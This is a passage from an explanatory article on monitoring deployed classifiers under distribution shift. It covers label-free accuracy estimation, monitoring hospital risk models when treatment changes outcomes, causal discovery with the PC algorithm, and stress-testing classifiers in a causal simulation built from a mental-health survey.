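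synthetic error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − synthetic error rate) on labelled cases

For example, suppose the synthetic labels give an error rate of 14% on 10,000 unlabelled patients. On 200 other patients whom doctors have diagnosed, the synthetic labels give 13% and the true labels give 18%. The estimated error rate is then 14 + (18 − 13) = 19%.

The 200 true labels alone would give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Adding synthetic labels reduces this to about 1.9 points if the two sets of labels disagree about whether the classifier was right for only 14 of the 200 patients. With poor synthetic labels, the monitor takes longer to detect a change, but its limit on false alarms still holds. However, the labelled patients must be a random sample of current patients. If doctors diagnose only those who look ill, the correction will be wrong for everyone else.

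### Estimating accuracy without labels

When no labels are available, several methods estimate what the accuracy would be under certain assumptions. **Importance weighting** reuses the labelled reference cases, giving more weight to those that have become common:

live error rate ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ], where w(x) = P_live(x) / P_ref(x)

Here f(xᵢ) is the prediction for reference case i, and 1[…] is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 otherwise. In the earlier covariate shift example, the share of cases with X = 1 fell from 50% to 20%, so reference cases with X = 1 get a weight of 0.4 and the others get 1.6. The weighted reference data give an accuracy of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50, which are exactly the true live values.

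With many inputs, the hospital cannot count how often each combination occurs, but it can use a domain classifier to estimate the weights. If the reference and live windows are the same size and the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of coming from the live window, the case's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Importance weighting assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. It also requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of live case must appear in the reference data. If a hospital opens a children's ward and its reference data contain only adults, reweighting the adults cannot give the error rate for children. The estimate is also imprecise when a group is common among live cases but rare in the reference data. Suppose patients over 85 make up 1% of 1,000 reference cases and half of the live cases. Each of the ten reference patients over 85 then gets a weight of 50, and the weighted estimate is about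 as precise as one from 40 equally weighted cases.

**Confidence-based estimates** use the classifier's probabilities. If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that this average often beat more complex estimators on synthetic data with covariate shift, though the best estimator depended heavily on the case.

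Many classifiers are overconfident, and *average thresholded confidence* partly corrects for this. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. If the classifier gets 10% of reference cases wrong, 10% of them fall below the threshold. If 17% of live cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated live error rate is 17%. Across a range of image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the threshold is still right for live data, which Garg and colleagues support mainly by experiment.

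A classifier can also lose its calibration when only the mix of cases changes. Suppose young and old patients both receive a score of 0.3, but the true risk is 0.2 for the young and 0.4 for the old. If the reference data contain equal numbers of each, the score is calibrated. If 90% of live patients with that score are old, the average risk at that score is 0.38.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) combines weighting with recalibration. The method assigns importance weights to the reference cases and uses the weighted cases to recalibrate the classifier's scores for the live data. It then adds up the expected results over the live cases to estimate accuracy, precision or recall. For example, a flagged patient with a recalibrated risk of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a true alarm and 0.3 of a false one. The error in the estimated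 accuracy is at most the average calibration error.

In tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models built from US census data, this method was more accurate overall than its competitors. Most of the team worked for NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software. They write that the method needs no assumptions about the nature of the covariate shift, but it still requires P(Y|X) to stay unchanged.

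**Disagreement between models** is another possible signal. A developer trains several classifiers on the same data with different random starting points and counts how often two of them disagree on live cases. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of the outcome and 80% of the classifiers predict it. Two randomly chosen classifiers disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and a single one is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate if the share of classifiers predicting an outcome matches its true probability.

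If the patient's true chance falls to 65% and the classifiers stay the same, they still disagree 32% of the time, but their error rate is now 41%. Garg and colleagues note that methods of this type require calibration on the live data, which neural networks calibrated on reference data seldom have. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) notes that one method, which trains an ensemble of models as a reference, needs access to the inner workings of the original classifier. A hospital that buys its classifier from a vendor may not have that access.

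### Why none of these methods can rule out concept drift

None of these methods would detect the weakened link in the worked example. The inputs have the same distribution as before, so every importance weight is 1. The scores are also unchanged, so the classifier's confidence and the disagreement rate stay the same. Each method's estimate would therefore stay at its old value, such as an accuracy of 0.80, while the true accuracy was 0.65.

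Garg and colleagues prove that, even if an analyst knows the reference distribution P(X, Y) and the live distribution P(X) perfectly, this isn't always enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy. Without further assumptions, the analyst can do so only if these distributions and what is known about the type of shift leave a single possible live P(Y|X). If two versions of P(Y|X) fit equally well, the unlabelled data look identical under both, so any method must give the same estimate for both. If the accuracies differ, that estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

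Estimating precision without new labels requires knowing whether the change is covariate shift or label shift, as did the earlier estimates of the outcome's frequency. If the share of cases with X = 1 in the worked example falls from 50% to 35%, precision is still 80% under covariate shift but 57% under label shift. If a pipeline fault is also possible, precision could have other values.

The estimates are still useful if the hospital stores them and compares them with the measured accuracy once labels arrive. Suppose importance weighting gave an estimated accuracy of 80% for March, and the measured accuracy turns out to be 65%. If overlap was good and the samples were large, a change in the mix of patients cannot explain the gap, so either P(Y|X) or the way the hospital records its data has changed.

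### When treatment changes the outcome

Staff who act on a score can change the label, as in the earlier example of early antibiotics for sepsis. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients at discharge and flags 200 as likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Without extra care, 50% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others would return. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for 180 of the flagged patients, which halves their risk. As a result, 55 of the 200 flagged patients return instead of 100, so the measured precision is 27.5% instead of 50%.

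Feedback can also make a classifier look better than it is. For example, a hospital may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient whose record already contains a high-risk score, and the score then helps cause the readmission it predicted.

The hospital could track only the patients who received no follow-up, since follow-up could not have changed their outcomes. In this example, only 20 of these 820 patients are flagged. Suppose the score gets worse at identifying high-risk patients, so that only 20% of flagged patients would return without follow-up. The table compares what the hospital wants to know with what it can measure.

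| | All 1,000 patients, if none had follow-up | The 820 patients without follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before the change | 18% | 11.0% |
| Error rate after the change | 24% | 11.7% |
| Precision before the change | 50% | 50% |
| Precision after the change | 20% | 20% |

A six-point rise in the error rate appears as a rise of less than one point in the untreated group, because that group excludes nearly all the patients for whom the classifier is failing. Precision shows the change because it is calculated only from flagged patients, but the hospital has just 20 flagged patients on whom to measure it.

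In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes among patients with similar scores. Performativity is the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. They prove that a monitor can use untreated patients alone, without modelling how doctors choose treatments, if either of two conditions holds.

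One condition is **conditional exchangeability**, which means that among patients with the same score, the doctors' decision to treat is unrelated to how a patient would fare without treatment. This holds if doctors base the decision on the score alone. If they also consider age, the monitor can compare patients with the same score and age.

The other condition is **constant selection bias**. Doctors may choose the sickest flagged patients for follow-up, as long as the gap in risk between the untreated patients and all flagged patients stays the same. If untreated flagged patients always return 10 percentage points less often than all flagged patients would without follow-up, and the true rate falls from 50% to 20%, the hospital measures a fall from 40% to 10%. Both measured rates are too low, but the 30-point fall is correct. If doctors get better at spotting the sickest patients, the measured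 rate may fall from 40% to 30% and cause a false alarm, even though the true rate hasn't changed.

Both conditions are claims about what causes patients to receive treatment. Nobody can confirm them from hospital records, because the records do not show how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Performance monitoring therefore depends on causal assumptions here, even if every outcome arrives on time.

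Feng and colleagues also simulated different levels of trust in the classifier. When its errors were worst among the highest-risk patients, greater trust generally delayed detection, because doctors left fewer of those patients untreated. They compared their monitor with one that weights untreated patients to stand in for treated ones. At the highest level of trust, the weighted monitor never detected the problem, even though it had the exact treatment probabilities.

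Feng and colleagues then applied their monitor to the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. They suggest several possible causes: anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered the mix of surgical patients, and infection had affected patients' health.

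That result depends on Feng and colleagues' assumption of conditional exchangeability. They simulated the monitoring on past records, so the score did not guide the anaesthetists. The anaesthetists may have used information missing from the score to judge which patients were most likely to be sick, and given drugs to those patients. A change in their prescribing could then have changed which patients went untreated and set off the alarm without any fall in the model's performance.

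### Choosing what to monitor

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared several monitors for a readmission model like the one above. Their model predicts each patient's risk both with and without a follow-up appointment. They considered three criteria for acceptable performance:

- **Average predictive value.** Precision must stay above a set level, and so must the share of unflagged patients who are not readmitted. Staff can understand this easily, but a decline in one group may disappear in the average.
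- **Predictive value in each subgroup.** The same figures must stay above set levels in every group that the hospital has defined in advance. This requires more data at the start and a correction for multiple tests.
- **No overconfidence.** Predicted risks must not be more extreme than the true risks for any kind of patient, beyond a small margin. This is the strictest criterion, and a model that was poorly calibrated from the beginning can violate it.

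A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, tracks each criterion. If the required precision is 50%, a flagged patient who is not readmitted adds 0.5 to the sum, and one who is readmitted subtracts 0.5. If precision drops to 20%, the sum grows by an average of 0.3 per flagged patient. At each step the monitor uses the past starting point that gives the largest sum, so a long good record does not offset a recent decline. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum crosses a limit chosen through simulations to control false alarms.

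The monitors for the first two criteria correct for treatment by *inverse propensity weighting*, which divides each observed outcome by the probability of the treatment the patient received. In the earlier example, a flagged patient had a 10% chance of receiving no follow-up, so each of the 20 untreated flagged patients counts as ten. The weighting works only if every patient has some chance of either option, a condition called *positivity*. Doctors come closer to violating positivity as they follow an accurate classifier more closely. The overconfidence monitor doesn't need these weights because it compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk under the treatment the patient received.

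Each monitor ran on observational and randomised data. In the observational data, simulated doctors followed the model closely. In the randomised data, follow-up was assigned at random, with odds that favoured the model's recommendation less strongly. For a patient whose predicted risk falls by 50 percentage points with follow-up, the chance of getting it was about 95% in the observational data and 73% in the randomised data.

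The twelve simulated settings combined three choices. The relationship between patients and outcomes changed either for those with follow-up or those without it. The change affected all patients, a subgroup defined correctly in the monitor, or a subgroup defined incorrectly in it. The true risks moved by either 10 or 20 percentage points. In every setting, the change came after the 500th patient.

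A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but among the slowest in other settings. Its speed in the first case was partly an artifact, because measured precision had already dropped when doctors began using the model, before anything went wrong. A hospital that tested the monitor only on that kind of change might conclude that it was the best choice.

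Of those that accounted for treatment, the monitor for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful, and its advantage tended to be greater when the change was smaller or affected fewer patients. The second most powerful was the monitor for either average or subgroup predictive value, depending on how widespread the change was and whether the subgroup monitor had the right subgroup.

Randomised data sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it down when the change affected patients without follow-up. The simulated doctors left most patients without follow-up, so the observational data contained more information about that group, and randomisation moved some of those patients into the follow-up group. The overconfidence monitor did about equally well with either kind of data. Feng and colleagues conclude that using it on observational data is a reasonable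 strategy for this model, which would let the hospital avoid running a randomised trial.

That conclusion may be too favourable to observational data. The simulated doctors based their decisions only on the model's predictions, so conditional exchangeability held by construction. Real doctors also take into account what they notice about a patient, such as frailty or living alone. If the model lacks that information, observational monitoring can be biased, but randomised monitoring is not. Feng and colleagues also assumed that errors in estimating the treatment probabilities were negligible, which helped the observational versions of the first two monitors.

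### Outcomes that nobody observes

A decision can leave an outcome unchanged but prevent anyone from observing it. Feng and colleagues trace this problem to research on diagnostic tests in the 1980s, where it is known as *verification bias*. If only patients with a suspicious scan have a biopsy, a hospital can measure how many of those patients have cancer, but not how many cancers the scans missed.

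Lending has the same problem, because the bank in the first section never learned whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it refuses everyone above a certain risk score, it may keep refusing good customers after the score has stopped predicting their risk accurately. Inverse propensity weighting cannot help, because the probability of observing repayment is zero for refused applicants, so the bank has no outcomes from them to weight.

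The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it refuses 5,000 people a year and approves 2% of them at random, it makes 100 additional loans. If 30 of those borrowers default, the estimated default rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The bank would bear the cost of 30 defaults and could still detect only a large change in the default rate.

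## Building a causal simulation and checking it against data

A bank can test changes on simulated borrowers without risking real defaults. But the results are useful only if simulated borrowers respond to a change as real ones would, and a good match with past records is not enough to show that they do.

Lafrance and colleagues built a simulation from the Open Sourcing Mental Illness survey, which asks people about mental health in technology workplaces. They learned a causal graph from the survey, fitted an equation to each variable, and sampled synthetic respondents from the equations. The simulation has 23 variables, including age, employer policies and attitudes to mental illness. The classifiers they wanted to test predict one of these, whether the respondent has sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They call the simulation a "digital twin", an engineering term for a computer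 model of a particular machine or process, but describe it as a useful proxy with known limitations.

### Learning the graph

Lafrance and colleagues learned the graph with the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, demonstrate it on a graph with four variables. To make their example concrete, suppose that flu and urinary infections both cause fever, that fever leads people to take paracetamol, and that nothing else connects the four. The algorithm receives only the data and proceeds as follows:

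1. It draws a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
2. It deletes the line between any two variables that are independent. Flu is equally common among people with and without a urinary infection, so that line goes.
3. It deletes the line between any two variables that become independent once a third is held constant. Among people with a fever, those with flu are no more likely to take paracetamol than the rest, and the same is true among people without a fever. The line from flu to paracetamol goes, as does the one from urinary infection to paracetamol. With more variables, the algorithm would go on to hold two constant, then three.
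4. It looks for arrows that meet. Flu and urinary infection each have a line to fever but none to each other, and they were independent without holding fever constant. Both arrows must therefore point into fever. If fever caused either infection, the two infections would be correlated.
5. It orients what is left. An arrow from paracetamol to fever would make paracetamol independent of flu, but the two are correlated, so the arrow runs from fever to paracetamol.

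The algorithm can't always determine the direction of every line. In the earlier example, smoking → lung cancer → weight loss, it would find the two lines but not their directions. The data would fit equally well if both arrows were reversed, or if cancer caused both smoking and weight loss. In all three graphs, smoking gives no further information about weight loss once a doctor knows whether the patient has cancer.

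Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) cites a 1990 theorem by Verma and Pearl that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same lines and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that meet, like those in step 4.

Expert knowledge can narrow the class. For example, knowing that lung cancer does not cause people to take up smoking rules out two of the three graphs. Lafrance and colleagues required that no survey variable causes age, gender, self-employment or a family history of mental illness, and that treatment causes no other survey variable. With these constraints, every line in their graph had a direction.

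Some of the constraints are debatable. One survey question asks whether respondents know their employer's options for mental-health care, and people may well learn about these options by seeking treatment. The constraints also rule out any arrow between age and self-employment, so the two are independent in the simulation even if older respondents are more often self-employed.

The algorithm can also make mistakes because its independence tests use a limited sample. If a test misses a weak dependence, the algorithm deletes a real line, and the error can carry over into later steps. *3off2*, which describes a rival method, notes that errors accumulate because the result depends on the tests' significance level and the order in which the algorithm takes the variables. Glymour and Spirtes's guarantees for PC apply as the sample grows without limit. In general they give no error probability or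 confidence interval for a graph learned from a finite sample.

The algorithm can get the graph wrong even with unlimited data if two effects cancel out. Suppose age raises the risk of a stroke, but doctors give older patients a drug that lowers the risk by exactly the same amount. Age and stroke are then independent overall, so the algorithm wrongly deletes the line between them. The assumption that no such cancellations occur is called *faithfulness*.

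### From a graph to synthetic people

The graph shows which variables each equation needs. For a numerical variable with causes, Lafrance and colleagues use a linear equation:

value = b + β₁ × cause₁ + β₂ × cause₂ + … + noise

For a yes-or-no variable, the simulation uses logistic regression, which converts the same kind of sum into a probability. For a variable with more than two categories, it uses multinomial regression, which computes one sum per category and picks the category with the highest probability. Variables without causes have no equation, so the simulation samples categories at their observed frequencies and draws numbers from a mixture of bell curves fitted to the data.

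The simulation creates a synthetic respondent by first drawing the variables that have no causes, then generating each remaining variable after its causes. Each β is the strength of one causal link, and an analyst can change it without changing the other equations. Lafrance and colleagues chose simple equations for this reason. A neural network might imitate the survey more closely, but it has no single number for the link between two variables.

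The simple equations restrict how a cause can affect another variable. The survey's categories enter them as numeric codes with one β per cause, so if "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" are coded 0 to 3, each step must have the same effect on the log-odds of treatment. The linear equation is never used for the survey, because age is its only numerical variable and has no causes.

The noise in the yes-or-no equations also affects the strength of a link. Lafrance and colleagues add normally distributed noise to the sum and record a "yes" if the resulting probability exceeds 50%. If the fitted probability of treatment for a group is 70%, about 69% of the synthetic group will seek treatment when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.7, and 80% when it has a standard deviation of 1. With the wrong amount of noise, the stress test starts from a link that is too strong or too weak.

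### Three acceptance checks

Before changing anything, Lafrance and colleagues compare the covariances between variables, the distribution of each variable, and the performance of classifiers in the real and simulated data. They run the same checks on LUCAS, a small synthetic dataset with a known causal graph.

| | Requirement | Survey | LUCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance error (RMSEA) | at most 0.08 | 0.0678 | 0.0152 |
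| Single-variable distributions | no clear difference | passed | passed |
| XGBoost precision, real / simulated | similar | 0.796 / 0.796 | 0.825 / 0.821 |
| Random forest accuracy, real / simulated | similar | 0.811 / 0.802 | 0.842 / 0.837 |

On the LUCAS data, the PC algorithm recovered the published graph exactly. This is good evidence that the software works, but LUCAS is an easy case because its data come from a known graph. Nobody knows whether the survey data meet the algorithm's assumptions.

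**Covariance fit.** The fitted model implies a covariance for every pair of variables. A statistic called χ² measures how far these are from the observed covariances, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) adjusts it for sample size N and degrees of freedom df:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))], or 0 if χ² is below df

The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of covariances and variances minus the number of fitted parameters, and the survey model has 182. In a survey of 1,000 people, an RMSEA of 0.0678 would correspond to a χ² of about 1,018. A correct model would average 182, so the misfit would be far too large to be due to chance. Lafrance and colleagues accept it because they want a useful simulation rather than an exact theory. They also chose an RMSEA limit of 0.08 instead of the stricter 0.06 common in psychology, which this model's RMSEA exceeds.

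Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, argue that fixed cutoffs are valid only for data like those in the simulations that produced them. Most of the survey's variables are categorical, and *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* found that suitable RMSEA cutoffs for sparse ordered categories were generally much lower than the usual ones. Both studies concern factor models, in which unmeasured traits explain the answers, so their cutoffs do not transfer directly, but they suggest that 0.08 is lenient.

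Even with a lower limit, the size of the misfit would be an unreliable guide to how wrong the causal structure is, as Hayduk (2014) points out in *Shame for disrespecting evidence*. A model with its causal arrows reversed can fit perfectly, and a small misfit can be the only sign of a serious error.

**Single-variable distributions.** This check uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for numeric variables and requires a p-value above 0.05. For categorical variables, it uses Cramér's V, which is 0 if the real and simulated frequencies are identical, and requires a value below 0.1. The check is easy to pass for variables without causes, since the simulation copies their distributions from the data.

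Age passed the check, but later results suggest a small mismatch. Lafrance and colleagues generated 21 batches of 500 synthetic respondents for their drift experiment, which does not alter age. All 21 p-values for age were below 0.23. If the simulated ages followed the real distribution, only about five would be that low.

Classifier performance is the most relevant check for a stress test because it involves the relation between the inputs and treatment. But it is an average, so it could miss a simulation that makes the classifier's task too easy for one group and too hard for another.

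### Two simulations that fit equally well

A simulation could pass all three checks perfectly and still give the wrong answer to a stress test. Suppose an analyst knows only whether each employee's mental health interferes with their work and whether they seek treatment. Half of employees report interference, and 80% of them seek treatment, compared with 20% of the others. A classifier that predicts treatment for everyone who reports interference, and for no one else, is 80% accurate.

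In one simulation, interference causes treatment. The program draws interference with a probability of 50%, then treatment with a probability of 80% if there is interference and 20% if there isn't. In the other simulation, treatment causes interference, perhaps because patients become more aware of their difficulties. The program draws treatment first, then interference, using the same probabilities. Both simulations produce the same proportions of answers (40% both, 10% interference only, 10% treatment only and 40% neither), so no check on the observed data can tell them apart, however large the survey.

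Now suppose that employers remove the interference for a random 30% of the people who have it.

| | Before, in both simulations | After, if interference causes treatment | After, if treatment causes interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reporting interference | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| Share seeking treatment | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 68% | 56% |

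If interference causes treatment, the people it no longer affects seek treatment less often, and the classifier stays as accurate as before. If treatment causes interference, they still seek treatment and the classifier misses them. A company that required at least 75% accuracy would approve the classifier based on the first simulation and reject it based on the second.

Lafrance and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot establish which came first. They argue that the wording supports the causal direction they chose, because the question asks whether a condition interferes with work. That is reasonable, but someone who sought treatment years ago could be describing how they feel today.

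More flexible equations do not help. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that neural networks can represent any structural causal model with discrete variables, but also that, for almost every such model, some network matches all the observed data and still gives a different answer about an intervention. *Validating Causal Inference Methods* (Parikh, 2022) describes software that uses this ambiguity to generate data virtually indistinguishable from a real sample while letting the user choose the size of the causal effect.

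### Hidden causes and curved relations

A third simulation, in which the severity of a person's condition causes both interference and treatment, would fit the same data. The survey does not record severity. In this simulation, removing the interference would leave treatment at 50%, and accuracy would again fall to 71%. The PC algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes like this one. If there is one, the algorithm may draw an arrow between two variables that do not affect each other.

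A related method, Fast Causal Inference, allows for hidden common causes and can sometimes detect them. Glymour and colleagues report that its results are correct in large samples even when there are hidden causes. When the data don't determine whether a line in the graph ends in an arrowhead, the method marks that end with a circle. A simulation can't run with these ends undecided, so the analyst has to choose an arrow or a hidden cause and repeat the stress test for each plausible choice.

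Curved relations cause a different kind of error. Very low and very high blood potassium are both dangerous. If the two dangers are about equal and equally common, the best straight-line equation has a β close to zero, so potassium has almost no effect in the simulation. Halving that β in a stress test would change almost nothing. The covariance check would miss the problem because the real covariance is also close to zero. The classifier check might reveal it, because a classifier that had learned the curve would do worse on the simulated patients.

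Nonlinear relationships can also help identify the direction of an arrow. If Y equals some function of X plus independent noise, the same description usually fails with X and Y swapped, because the leftover noise then depends on the supposed cause. Linear relationships work too if the noise is not Gaussian. However, *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) notes that restricting a model to Gaussian or discrete distributions makes equivalent graphs impossible to tell apart. Lafrance and colleagues use equations of these kinds.

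### Evidence from outside the dataset

Experiments are the most direct test. In the example above, employers could offer the programme to 1,000 randomly chosen employees. The share seeking treatment would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 41% from 50%. This would rule out one direction but could not distinguish the reversed arrow from the hidden cause, because both predict 50%.

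Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure. They list every candidate model that fits the data, run an intervention on which the candidates disagree, and discard those that predicted the wrong result. They stop when no intervention within the budget would distinguish the remaining models. If the true model was on the list, every remaining model correctly predicts the results of all interventions within that budget, even if several graphs are left.

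They tested the procedure on networks that read images of three digits, whose ink colour tracked the size of the number. Some networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, yet disagreed with labels based on shape after 26% of edits to a single digit. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to determine what a network was responding to. Its guarantee could fail without warning when the true explanation was missing from the list, but 20 extra random edits exposed 69% of the invalid guarantees. Editing images is easy and harmless, but a hospital cannot infect patients to find out the direction of a causal link.

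Data from several sites can substitute for an experiment. Suppose that only 35% of employees at a second company report interference. If interference causes treatment and that mechanism is the same at both companies, 80% of those employees should still seek treatment. If treatment causes interference and the companies differ only in how common treatment is, the figure should be 57%. The comparison fails if both mechanisms differ, so it requires some knowledge of what the companies have in common.

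**Expert knowledge** can supply causal directions that no dataset contains, but a wrong one may not show up in any measure of fit. *CausalShift* (2026), a framework for handling distribution shift, uses its full set of causal tools only when an expert supplies the graph or several discovery algorithms agree on one. Agreement between algorithms is weaker evidence, because they may all assume there are no hidden causes.

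In *Causal Structure Learning Assumptions Shape Counterfactual Safety*, Avilés, Gracia and colleagues (2026) tested how expert constraints affect causal graphs for a simulated self-driving car. They learned the graphs from driving data and used them to recommend manoeuvres that would avoid a crash. The PC algorithm, run without constraints, sometimes recommended unsafe manoeuvres. The researchers trace these errors to wrong arrows between actions and collisions. A different algorithm recommended a varied set of safe manoeuvres with expert constraints, and fewer but still safe ones without them. They did not run PC with constraints, so the study does not establish that constraints would have made PC's recommendations safe.

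**Worst-case bounds** can sometimes prove a simulation wrong without an experiment. Suppose doctors give a drug to 60% of patients, and 70% of those patients survive. If everyone had received the drug, overall survival would have been at least 42%, the figure if all the other patients had died on it, and at most 82%, the figure if they had all lived. A simulation that predicts 90% is therefore wrong, whatever hidden reasons the doctors had for choosing whom to treat, but these bounds can't establish whether a prediction of 70% is right.

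Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, extended these bounds to sequences of treatments and applied them to Pulse, a simulator of human physiology. They compared it with the records of 11,094 intensive-care patients with sepsis and found errors in 10 of 14 measurements, such as blood sodium that was too high and skin temperature that was too low. Comparing averages directly would have been misleading. For blood bicarbonate, the simulation broke the bounds under one course of treatment but not another, even though it looked closer to the records under the first.

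This test would reveal little about the survey simulation. Pulse is built on physiology, so its predictions can conflict with hospital records, but a structural causal model that reproduced the survey's joint distribution exactly would satisfy the bounds automatically, whichever way its arrows pointed. Lafrance and colleagues instead rebuilt their simulation with several different graphs and reran the stress test on each.

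## Weakening one causal link until the classifier fails

Each causal link in the survey simulation has a coefficient β that sets its strength. The stress test of Lafrance and colleagues multiplies one of these coefficients by a chosen factor:

β′ = (1 + δ) β

A δ of −0.35 weakens the link by 35%, and a δ of −1 would remove it. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a baseline dataset with the original coefficients and score the classifier on it.
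2. Change δ by a small amount.
3. Generate a new dataset from the altered equations.
4. Score the same classifier on the new dataset, without retraining it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until δ reaches the end of the chosen range.

Lafrance and colleagues call the plot of performance against δ a *robustness curve*. The *breaking point* is the smallest tested change that pushes performance below a limit chosen in advance.

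Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, study a more general version of this idea. They define "stability" as the size of the smallest shift of any kind that raises the average loss past a limit. They argue that analysts find it easier to name a tolerable loss than to guess how large a shift to prepare for. For example, a bank knows roughly how many bad loans it can absorb but can't easily predict how much its mix of borrowers will change. The breaking point also lets analysts start from a tolerable loss, but it covers only the link they chose to weaken.

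### Fewer people seek treatment

Lafrance and colleagues imagine that employees come to see professional treatment as useless or hard to get. People whose mental health interferes with their work still report this in the survey, but fewer of them seek treatment and more try to help themselves. The simulation represents this change by weakening the link from interference to treatment. The classifier, an XGBoost model that combines many small decision trees, learned from the original survey that interference is a strong sign of treatment. As the link weakens, the classifier should wrongly predict treatment more often.

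Lafrance and colleagues set the limit at a precision of 0.70. This is 40% higher than the 0.50 expected from flagging people at random, since about half of the respondents had sought treatment. They weaken the link in 20 equal steps from δ = 0 to δ = −0.5. The robustness curve uses 200 synthetic people per step and averages precision over the latest 300, while the paper's tables use 500 people per step.

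On the curve, precision drops by about 0.15 and settles below the limit at a δ of about −0.35. A random forest, another classifier built from decision trees, fails at a similar point. Lafrance and colleagues conclude that the XGBoost model can tolerate the link weakening by up to about 35%.

### How exact the breaking point is

The tabulated results are much less smooth than that conclusion suggests. These are some of the 21 batches:

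| δ | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.789 |
| −0.10 | 0.801 | 0.838 | 0.803 |
| −0.15 | 0.683 | 0.836 | 0.738 |
| −0.20 | 0.739 | 0.822 | 0.774 |
| −0.25 | 0.707 | 0.839 | 0.771 |
| −0.30 | 0.644 | 0.789 | 0.734 |
| −0.35 | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.739 |
| −0.40 | 0.662 | 0.783 | 0.714 |
| −0.50 | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.702 |

Precision first falls below 0.70 at δ = −0.15 and then recovers. At −0.35, the stated breaking point, it is 0.717, which is above the limit. Much of this movement is noise, because the classifier flags about 270 of the 500 people in a batch, which gives precision a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. The share of people who had sought treatment also varies between batches. Accuracy, recall and specificity together imply that it was only about 41% at −0.30, the lowest of any batch. Precision falls when this share falls, even if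 the causal link has not changed.

The breaking point also depends on the rule for reading the table. Under the formal definition, it is the first step below the limit, −0.15. Lafrance and colleagues elsewhere require three consecutive steps below the limit, which gives −0.275. The rolling average on the robustness curve also delays the breaking point by about 0.02 in δ, because each average includes people from earlier steps.

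To measure the noise, they repeated the simulation 50 times with different random seeds and applied the three-step rule each time. The average breaking point was −0.327, with a 95% interval from −0.444 to −0.206. They recommend treating the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

This interval covers only the chance differences between batches of synthetic people, which an analyst can nearly eliminate by simulating more people, with little extra computation. With 50,000 people per step, the standard error of precision would be about 0.3 percentage points. More synthetic people would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from estimating the coefficients and training the classifier on a limited number of real respondents. Resampling the respondents, then refitting the simulation and retraining the classifier each time, would give a wider interval that includes this uncertainty.

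Lafrance and colleagues write that small variations in the limit do not affect their qualitative conclusions, but the breaking point is sensitive to them. Under the three-step rule, a limit of 0.75 moves the breaking point to −0.125, and a limit of 0.65 leaves none in the tested range. A company using the test should therefore set its limit before seeing the curve, based on the cost of a false alarm.

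### What a weaker coefficient represents

If people with interference seek treatment less often and nobody else changes, the overall share seeking treatment should fall. The share implied by the tables barely does, averaging about 50% over the first ten batches and 47% over the rest, and it is 49% at δ = −0.5. Recall falls by ten percentage points in the table, although Lafrance and colleagues describe it as stable on the robustness curve.

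Both results make sense if the weaker coefficient also makes people *without* interference more likely to seek treatment. In the earlier example, half of employees report interference, 80% of them seek treatment, and 20% of the others do. The classifier flags everyone who reports interference. In a logistic regression, β is the gap between the two groups' log-odds, which are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so β is 2.77. Halving β halves the gap, but the result depends on which group's log-odds change.

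| | Before | Only people with interference change | Both groups move towards the middle |
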